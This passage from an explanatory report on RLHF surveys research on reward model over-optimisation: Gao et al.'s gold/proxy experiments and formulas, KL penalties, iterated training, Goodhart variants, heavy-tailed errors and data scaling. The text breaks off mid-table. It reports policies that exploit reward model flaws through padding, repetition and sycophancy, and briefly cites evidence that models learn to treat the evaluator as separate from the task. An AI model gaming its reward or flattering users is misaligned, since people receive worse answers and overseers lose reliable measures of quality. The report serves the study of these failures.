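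Asking several people to judge each response helps only if they are usually right. If each labeler independently has a 60% chance of choosing the better answer, a majority of five is right 68% of the time. If a persuasive falsehood lowers each labeler's chance to 45%, the majority is right only 41% of the time. Reducing errors caused by persuasive falsehoods requires better individual judgments, which might come from experts, more time, fact-checking tools or other help in finding flaws.

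Some biases come from both people's judgements and the reward model's errors. Overall, Stiennon and colleagues' reward model favoured edits that improved a summary nearly as often as people did. When the edit also made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%. Shortening made people slightly less likely to favour an improved summary, and the reward model much less likely to. Better training could close the 14-point gap, but it wouldn't remove the people's own bias.

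Sycophancy is a similar problem, and it comes partly from the limits of human labelers and partly from the reward model. Labelers in Sharma and colleagues' study, who had no internet access, tended to prefer truthful, well-explained corrections, but did so less reliably for difficult misconceptions. The reward model chose more truthful answers when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the start of the conversation, so by default it was evidently not using all of its ability to distinguish truthful answers.

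The apology collapse looks like a reward model error, since people are unlikely to prefer endless apologies. The GPT-4o update is closer to a human error, or at least a poor choice of which human judgments to reward. Many users liked the answers, so a more accurate model of their ratings would not have solved the problem.

### Loss of diversity

RLHF can also make a model's responses more alike. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better than supervised ones, but produced significantly less varied output.

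More recent evidence is consistent with this but less direct. Huang and colleagues observed that responses to the same prompt became more similar late in training, and that the reward model often gave them nearly identical scores, which also slows further learning. Their main goal was to improve the reward model, and they did not compare diversity across training methods.

The objective reduces variety even when the reward is perfect, so less variety is not necessarily a sign of reward hacking. In the earlier example of three beach-post summaries, a β of 0.1 raised the highest-scoring summary from 10% of responses to 99.99%. If that summary really is the best, readers who need only one are no worse off.

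Small errors in the scores can have the same effect when several answers are equally good. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow and the reference policy says "red" and "green" equally often. If the reward model scores "red" 0.1 higher and β is 0.02, the best policy says "red" about 148 times as often as "green", because e^(0.1 / 0.02) ≈ 148. Someone judging a single answer would not notice this, since "red" is a correct answer.

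For some tasks, variety is part of what people want. Someone who asks for ten story ideas will be disappointed if they all have the same plot. A reward model that scores each response separately can't detect the repetition, since each might deserve a high score on its own. The developer would have to compare sets of responses to find the problem.

Loss of diversity and reward hacking often occur together. Once a policy finds a pattern that the reward model overrates, it tends to use that pattern everywhere, as with the stubborn landlords and the replies that began with "Okay". In those cases the repetition is a useful warning, because the pattern is easier to spot across many responses than in any single one. But a policy can also write the same good answer every time, so a developer still has to check the answer's quality.

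## How Gao et al. measured over-optimisation

Over-optimisation appears as a change in trend, so detecting it requires measuring quality repeatedly during training, which soon becomes expensive with human judges. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $242 to compare one model's answers to 805 instructions with a reference model's. At that price, 20 measurements on each of ten training runs would cost $48,400, and neighbouring measurements might still be too close to tell apart.

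Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a reward model in place of people.

### The gold reward model

The researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the *gold* reward model, treating its scores as the truth. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, just as ordinary reward models are trained on comparisons labelled by people. Scoring a response with the gold model takes little compute, so the researchers could track true quality, as they had defined it, throughout optimisation.

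The experiment had four steps:

1. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already fine-tuned on human-written answers, wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions.
2. The gold model scored both responses in each pair, and the higher-scoring one always counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons.
3. The researchers trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for testing.
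4. They optimised the policy against one proxy at a time, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and recorded both scores along the way.

A few runs used a 6-billion-parameter policy. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment that tested the penalty. After the runs, the researchers shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold score of 1 is therefore about one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

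For best-of-n, Gao et al. reused one large set of responses for every value of n. Suppose the set has four responses, which form six possible pairs. The response the proxy ranks first would be chosen from three of these pairs, the second from two and the third from one. The expected gold score for best-of-2 is therefore half the top response's gold score, plus a third of the second's and a sixth of the third's.

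One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked:

| Responses sampled | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
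| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score rises because extra candidates can only raise the maximum. The gold score moves up and down, and shows a clear trend only when averaged over many prompts. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle, so its judgments don't always match a person's.

### Two formulas for the gold score

On average, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to the gold scores from best-of-n and another to those from reinforcement learning. Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance.

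Best-of-n: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

A larger α gives more gain at a given distance, and a larger β makes the gain fade sooner. Both coefficients depend on the optimisation method and the proxy. This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.

The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak.

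For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is α − β ln d − β. The gain peaks where this slope is zero, at d = exp(α/β − 1), and equals βd there. It returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n (round numbers, not fitted values), the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats.

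| KL divergence (nats) | d | Responses per prompt | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | about 150 | 1.20 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 3.2 | about 60,000 | 1.16 |
| 16 | 4 | about 24 million | 0.80 |
| 25 | 5 | about 200 billion | 0 |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak. Generating 60,000 responses instead of 1,400 takes more than 40 times as much computing but loses only 7% of the gain. In this example, a developer using best-of-n would waste a lot of computing long before the answers became noticeably worse. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion responses per prompt, which nobody is likely to generate.

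Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, again chosen for illustration, the gold score peaks at about 55 nats with a gain of 1.48 and returns to zero at about 400 nats.

### How well the formulas fit

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the original results, which someone can usually get by trying enough formulas.

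The test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker. The researchers fitted it to the low-KL part of their runs and checked it against the rest, but they had the whole curves available when they chose the formula.

Gao et al. found both formulas by trying several forms and keeping the ones that worked, rather than deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small changes, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) would solve this, but that version extrapolated much worse. They also tried replacing ln d with a power of d, but this added another number to fit, and the best exponents were small, which makes a power curve look much like a logarithm.

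The proxy scores were harder to model. They rose roughly linearly with d, but a straight line did not fit them well, and extrapolations to higher KL divergence were too low. This limits the formulas' practical use, because in ordinary RLHF the developer sees only the proxy score and would still need some measurements of true quality to estimate α and β for the gold score.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

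Larger proxies produced higher gold scores. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every proxy size, and only β changed, falling as the proxies grew.

If α stays fixed, a small fall in β makes a large difference because β is inside an exponential. In the illustrative case with α = 0.6, reducing β from 0.20 to 0.15 moves the peak from about 55 nats to about 400 and doubles the gain there, from about 1.5 to 3.0. The effect may be smaller with the real fitted values, but the direction is the same. A better reward model raises the best attainable quality and lets training continue longer before quality falls.

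More comparisons also helped, once there were more than the roughly 2,000 that reward models needed to do better than chance. New comparisons helped more than repeated passes over the same ones. Reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons had an average loss of 0.686 on unseen data, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over those comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of training steps, lowered it to 0.655.

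Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding contradicted other results inside OpenAI and might be specific to their set-up. They also found no formula for the amount of data as clean as the one for reward model size.

Gao et al. suspected that two reward models with the same loss on unseen comparisons would be equally hard to exploit, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and found a counterexample. They trained five reward models of the same size on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The one with the highest loss did not over-optimise under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did.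 Developers therefore can't rely on small differences in loss to choose the reward model that is hardest to exploit.

### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues compared a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one and saw no sign that the larger, more capable policy found the flaws in a reward model sooner. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. The result was similar whether the proxy had 12 million parameters or 3 billion.

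Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and a newer experiment suggests that the effect of policy size depends on the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write stories. Their reward models read two stories and named the better one, rather than giving scores. Some gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, served as the gold standard.

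With a 4-billion-parameter judge that gave only verdicts, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. With a judge of the same size that reasoned before giving its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak but started to decline after about step 130, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320. The two smallest policies were still near their best when the measurements ended at about step 460.

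In one comparison, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a reasoning judge fell from a peak of 803 Elo points to 501 at the end of training. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means that the gold model would rate the policy's peak version above its final version about 85% of the time.

These results do not directly contradict Gao and colleagues'. Raychev and colleagues used an online form of DPO instead of PPO, and they located the peaks by training step rather than KL divergence. A larger policy could peak at an earlier step simply because it moves further per step, although in Gao and colleagues' runs the larger policy moved less per step. Gao and colleagues' finding is best read as applying to the two policies they tested, and the peak for a much larger policy may be in a different place.

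### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score began to fall at a higher KL divergence.

Best-of-n chooses among responses sampled from the starting policy, so its KL divergence from that policy grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step updates the policy left by the previous step, so the changes accumulate. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

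Some of that drift may be unrelated to quality. A policy that starts writing "large" instead of "big" moves away from the starting policy even if neither reward model scores the words differently, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare amounts of optimisation across methods. They explained in an online discussion that they had used it mostly because earlier work did.

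The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher.

A limit in nats therefore does not carry over from one set-up to another. OpenAI reported in an earlier post, *Measuring Goodhart's law*, that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation had typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. A developer could use that figure as a rough starting point for a similar task and reward model, but not as a general safety limit.

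### The KL penalty as early stopping

Many developers add a KL penalty partly to prevent over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues tested several penalty weights, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score was the same whatever the weight. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point, which stopping an unpenalised run earlier would also have done.

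The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not raise the gold score. This widened the gap between the two, so someone watching only the proxy would have been more misled.

PPO's own limit on the size of each step also made KL divergence grow more slowly. The researchers did not know why this indirect limit led to less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

Gao et al. warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, most of which they left at their defaults. Coste et al.'s findings are at least compatible with the result. When they trained against a single reward model, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate the fall in gold score, and this significantly reduced the final quality. Stopping training well before the peak would also prevent the fall and reduce the final quality.

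Under either method, the developer has to know roughly where the peak is. A penalty weight or stopping point that works for one reward model may restrict optimisation too much for a larger one and too little for a smaller one.

### Repeated rounds of fresh comparisons

A developer can also stop training once the policy has moved a short distance, collect comparisons of the new policy's responses, train a new reward model on them and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate how much this would help.

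Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k, so its gain is (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)). Adding up k rounds gives:

gold gain = d × (α − β ln d + β ln k)

The extra gain over a single round is β × d × ln k. With the earlier illustrative values, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, a single round to d = 10 gains 1.39. Four rounds of 2.5 gain 1.04 each, or 4.17 in total. The difference is 0.2 × 10 × ln 4, or about 2.77.

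The gain depends on ln k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, here about 1.39. Going from one round to two requires one more set of comparisons, while going from four to eight requires four more. If people supply the labels, each further improvement of the same size therefore costs more.

The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so each new reward model must be as good for the current policy as the first was for the original one. It also assumes that distances add up, so four rounds of 2.5 take the policy to a total distance of 10, or 100 nats, even though each round on its own covers only 6.25 nats. Gao and colleagues based this second assumption on how KL divergence grew in their runs, but they did not test repeated rounds.

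The formula also fails if the rounds are too short. It implies that the gain grows without limit as k increases, because the fitted curve is infinitely steep at zero. Gao and colleagues expected some minimum useful distance per round but did not know what it was.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. Most of their proxies had 70 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO.

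The best approach was to train each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restart the policy from the supervised model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

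Continuing from the previous round's policy worked worst. The policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Its responses had become less varied, so later training had few different responses to learn from.

This counts against the formula, which assumes that each round continues from the last. But it is not a fair test, because the formula describes short rounds that each stop early, while Wolf and colleagues ran long rounds that had already damaged the policy before the new comparisons arrived. Their best approach breaks both of the formula's assumptions, because restarting the policy means that distances do not add up, and pooling the comparisons makes each reward model better than the one before. Fresh data clearly helped in their experiments, but β × d × ln k does not reliably estimate how much.

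### Noisy labels

The gold model always labelled the response it scored higher as better, whereas people disagree with one another and contradict their own earlier choices. Gao and colleagues tried adding randomness to the labels, but this made the results noisier, so they went back to consistent labels.

Coste and colleagues added the label noise missing from Gao et al.'s setup by reversing 25% of the labels in one version of their data, to imitate typical human disagreement. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, all from the open Pythia family. They trained the proxies on comparisons for 46,000 prompts and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm as the gold model.

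Gao et al. reproduced the general pattern with both PPO and best-of-n. Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold score, and further optimisation made over-optimisation worse. With best-of-n and no label noise, however, they found the fall in gold score difficult to see. Compute limited them to 12,500 responses per prompt, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence, which took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the fall appeared within this range.

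The shape of the best-of-n curve may explain the difficulty. In the illustrative case with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score at 8.4 nats is less than 3% below its peak. A slightly better reward model would move the peak to a higher KL divergence, and the researchers would not have had enough compute to measure the decline after it.

Over-optimisation was easier to spot in the PPO policies than in the best-of-n answers. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained against a single reward model named the right airport and then kept repeating that it was "a major hub" for various airlines and flights. The best-of-n answers were shorter, though some were wrong.

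Dubois and colleagues had already found that label noise mattered. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models using labels from three sources: 16 crowdworkers; 13 simulated annotators, made from several language models and prompts, with 25% of their labels reversed; and GPT-4 with a single prompt.

With the crowdworkers' labels, the policies' win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The noisy simulated annotators produced the same pattern. GPT-4 with a single prompt did not, although it agreed with the majority of human labelers about as often as another person did (65% for GPT-4 and 66% for a person). Its labels were much more consistent than people's, and they made best-of-1,024 sampling look much better than PPO, a result that human judgments contradicted. In further tests, over-optimisation was strongest when the simulation combined varied annotators with randomly reversed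 labels, but it also seemed to occur with the reversals alone.

Over-optimisation can occur without label noise, as Gao and colleagues found. Their result may differ from Dubois and colleagues' because their proxies were much smaller than the gold model and could not copy it fully, while Dubois and colleagues' reward models had 7 billion parameters. Noisy labels make the reward model worse, so over-optimisation should begin earlier with human labels than with a perfectly consistent labeler.

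### Other models and other curves

Gao and colleagues' gold model and proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have shared some mistakes. If they all overrated long answers, for example, a policy could write increasingly long ones without lowering its gold score, and the experiment would understate over-optimisation.

Coste and colleagues partly addressed this by using a LLaMA-based gold model with Pythia proxies. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, also used different model families, pairing a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based gold model with Qwen proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. They ran a larger version of the best-of-n experiment, with up to 300,000 comparisons, and focused on how the attainable gold score depends on the amount of data. They did not train any policies, so the reinforcement learning formula remains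 untested at that scale.

True quality does not always rise and then fall under optimization against an imperfect reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount. This proxy still ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n would not reduce true quality. The paper also cites an analysis of methods like best-of-n in which true quality can instead improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then improve, depending on the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues' curves therefore describe how a particular kind of learned reward model tends to fail, and other kinds may fail differently.

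### The missing human judgment

The synthetic set-up measures only how well a proxy copies the gold model. Gao and colleagues name this as its main limitation, because labels can also differ from what people want. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the judges approved more answers after RLHF even though the answers were no more accurate. A gold model trained on those judgments would also have scored the answers higher, so its scores would not have revealed the problem.

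The rise and fall is also well supported for human preferences. Crowdworkers in Dubois et al. preferred heavily optimised policies less than moderately optimised ones, as labelers in Stiennon et al. had with summaries. Neither study tested Gao et al.'s formulas, so the precise curves are established only for reward models standing in for people.

A gold model can miss repetition across a policy's outputs, as it did in Raychev and colleagues' work on stories. Their gold model was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories and agreed with 79% of the votes on pairs it had not seen. It gave high ratings to a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a verdict-only judge, even though 94% of the policy's stories at its peak opened with the same line.

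## Why over-optimisation happens and how much preference data delays it

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall of the gold score, but their formulas don't explain why it happens. To explain it, they used *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which describes four ways that optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal. Answer length, which reward models often overvalue, can illustrate all four.

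### Four ways for length to mislead

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose length is unrelated to quality, but longer answers happened to win slightly more of the training comparisons, so the reward model learned to score them slightly higher. The top-scoring answers will then score highly partly because they are better and partly because they are longer. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, because anyone who selects for an inexact measure also selects for its errors.

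Extremal Goodhart comes from leaving the range of the training data. Suppose the comparisons cover answers of 50 to 150 tokens, and within that range longer answers really are better. The reward model may learn to add the same amount for every extra token. In this invented example, true quality peaks at 200 tokens:

| Answer length (tokens) | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
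| 100 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 1.69 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 2.19 | 0.00 |

Within the training range, the reward model is off by at most about 0.06. It scores the 400-token answer five times as high as the 50-token one, but the longer answer is worse. The relationship can also change abruptly. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A similar case in text would be an answer that hits the token limit and stops mid-sentence.

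Causal Goodhart occurs when changing the measured feature does not change the goal. Longer answers may tend to be better only because informative answers need more words. A policy that pads its answers then raises its score without improving their quality. Gao and colleagues expected this effect to look much like regressional Goodhart in their results.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with its own aims. For example, a policy would have to work out that the reward model favours length and then pad its answers on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought their models were not capable enough to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. Wang and colleagues, whose 2026 survey covers much more capable models, cite evidence that training on harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this habit can carry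 over to other tasks.

### Why ordinary noise predicts no fall

The regressional effect has a simple formula. Let X be a response's gold score and Z the reward model's error, so that the proxy score is X + Z. If X and Z are independent and both follow a normal distribution, then on average:

true gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Both gains are measured from the average response, and Var is the variance. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts X from X + Z. That slope is the covariance of X and X + Z divided by the variance of X + Z, and the covariance equals Var(X) because the error Z is independent of X.

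If Var(X) is 1 and Var(Z) is 0.25, the fraction is 0.8. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then 1.6 points better on average, and one 4 points above is 3.2 points better. If the errors vary as much as quality does, the fraction falls to 0.5, and the same two responses are 1 and 2 points better.

Noise therefore shrinks the gain, but the fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score still means a better response on average. This effect alone would never make the gold score fall. It did fall, so either the errors break the formula's assumptions or another effect is involved.

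Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in the gold score to extremal Goodhart. They linked the regressional loss to α in their formulas for the score, and the extremal loss mostly to β. If so, repeated rounds of fresh comparisons would reduce the extremal loss but leave the regressional loss unchanged. They offered this as an interpretation and did not run an experiment to separate the two losses.

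### Rare but enormous errors

The formula assumes normally distributed errors, which are almost never enormous. A distribution has *heavy tails* if the chance of exceeding a given value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Stock market returns are a familiar example.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. With normally distributed errors, the link between the measure and the goal weakens very slowly as selection becomes stricter. With sufficiently heavy-tailed errors, the strong law can apply early. They estimate that even if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% of candidates, roughly the selectivity of best-of-7 sampling, can be counterproductive. Keeping only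 the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty may not protect against errors in the reward model. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while their true quality is no better.

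An over-optimised policy can behave normally most of the time but occasionally write a response that the reward model hugely overrates. Suppose the reference policy writes a response overrated by at least t points with probability 1/t³, and training raises that probability to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 points to the average reward, however large t is.

| Overrated by at least | Probability, reference policy | Probability, trained policy | KL divergence (nats) |
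|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 points | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |

Even with a weight of 1, the KL penalty would subtract only 0.0003 points from the second policy's 10-point gain in reward. If the probability of an error larger than t were e^−t instead, both policies would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

### Do reward models make such errors?

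Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. When the larger one scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the scores looked roughly normal. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, and the best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's responses. The chat model would almost never write this sequence. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model and gain only 0.02 points of reward.

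This is good evidence that those reward models don't meet the condition for catastrophic failure, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of heavy tails by raising a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs, which preserved the ranking but exaggerated the extremes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these scores and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed while the proxy score generally kept rising. With a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which counts large increases in a response's probability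 more heavily, the gold score usually rose and levelled off. By one version of this measure, the two policies in the table diverge by 11.5 and 18.4 nats, so exploiting larger errors no longer takes less divergence.

Light-tailed errors alone don't explain why gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty lets quality rise without limit. They think the most likely explanation for the fall is that a reward model's errors depend on the quality of the response.

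The drop in quality under heavy optimisation also suggests that the reward model's errors depend on how good a response is. If errors were independent of quality, a better response would always be more likely to score highly. Favouring high-scoring responses might then bring no improvement, but it couldn't make the average response worse than it was at the start. Yet the garbled summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' most heavily optimised policy were plainly worse than those of the supervised model it started from.

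A reward model's errors can cause over-optimisation even when they are unbiased. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a reward model that scores very good and very bad responses exactly but makes large errors in both directions on middling ones. Its highest scores go mostly to middling responses with large positive errors. The theory is not settled, though. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reports that dependence between quality and errors does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed. Which result applies may depend on how errors vary with quality in real reward models, which Kwa and colleagues did not measure.

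### Why an imperfect reward is almost never completely safe

An imperfect proxy is rarely guaranteed to be safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its average score can never lower the average true reward. They proved that if a policy can give its actions any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards values every policy equally.

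Ranking individual responses correctly is not enough. Suppose three summaries have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy scores them 0, 1.5 and 2.

| Policy | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the best summary 60% of the time and the worst 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Always writes the middle summary | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward. To rule this out, the proxy would also need to get the relative sizes of the gaps right.

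The same theorem applies even if we consider only policies that do well on the proxy. A finite list of policies does allow imperfect but unhackable proxies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. But a language model's probabilities can vary continuously, so its possible policies don't form a finite list.

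A hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to hacking, because the definition requires only that a harmful change exists, not that training is likely to find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more loosely, as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. By that standard, a policy just past the peak of Gao and colleagues' curves is over-optimised but not yet reward hacking.

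Skalse and colleagues conclude that a developer who optimises a reward has to limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. A developer who limits the amount of optimisation needs to know how much a given set of comparisons can support.

### A law for data and drift

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but not a clean formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best attainable gain in gold score is roughly proportional to:

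√(the smaller of ln M and K)

When the KL budget K is small, the gain depends on how far the policy can move. Once K passes about ln M, where M is the number of preference comparisons, the gain depends on the data instead, and a bigger budget only adds risk. That threshold is 9.2 nats for 10,000 comparisons and 11.5 for 100,000.

The proof treats training as a choice of one response from a large pool. True rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Two separate arguments limit the gain over an average response:

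1. **Data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so the most they can do is pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln N) above average, so the gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).
2. **Drift.** For any positive number t, a standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2. The limit is tightest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives σ√(2K).

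The smaller limit applies. Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can get close to it by comparing every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses, which takes roughly M comparisons, and choosing the highest-ranked relevant response that the KL budget allows. For large M and K, this method achieves at least about 1/√2, or 71%, of the limit. Noisy labels weaken the guarantee for smaller datasets but don't change its form.

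In this model the gain levels off but never falls, because the proof uses the best possible estimate of each reward given the comparisons, and optimising that estimate harder can't lower expected quality. The law therefore describes the height of the peak. In practice, the gain falls after the peak because real reward models are worse than this ideal, for example because they extend a pattern such as "longer is better" too far.

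### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they measured the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. They also reweighted the sampled responses to imitate the ideal KL-penalised policy.

For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a line based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain under best-of-n, and a line based on ln M explained 99.0%. Lines based on √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%. When the researchers added noise by reversing about a third of the labels, ln M did slightly better than √(ln M), at 95.4% compared with 95.1%. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fit better than ln M, significantly so when the labels were noiseless.

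The two are hard to tell apart because ln M only about doubles over the whole experiment, from 6.4 to 12.6, and the square root is almost a straight line over that range. The results clearly show diminishing returns, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula.

The experiment involved no human labels or policy training. It also increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from covering more subjects, and a developer who bought more comparisons for the same prompts might gain less.

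The law also doesn't give developers an exact KL budget. It depends on p, which is hard to measure, and the fits tested the height of the peak rather than its position. A budget that suits best-of-n could be wrong for reinforcement learning, which uses KL divergence less efficiently.

### What ten times the data buys

The law connects the cost of RLHF with over-optimisation, because buying comparisons is one way to raise the peak and delay the fall. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 multiplies the labelling cost by ten, but the predicted term grows much less:

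√(ln 100,000 / ln 10,000) = √(11.51 / 9.21) ≈ 1.12

The table continues the calculation at $5 per comparison, the lower end of Lambert's estimate.

| Comparisons | Labelling cost | √(ln M) | Relative to 10,000 comparisons |
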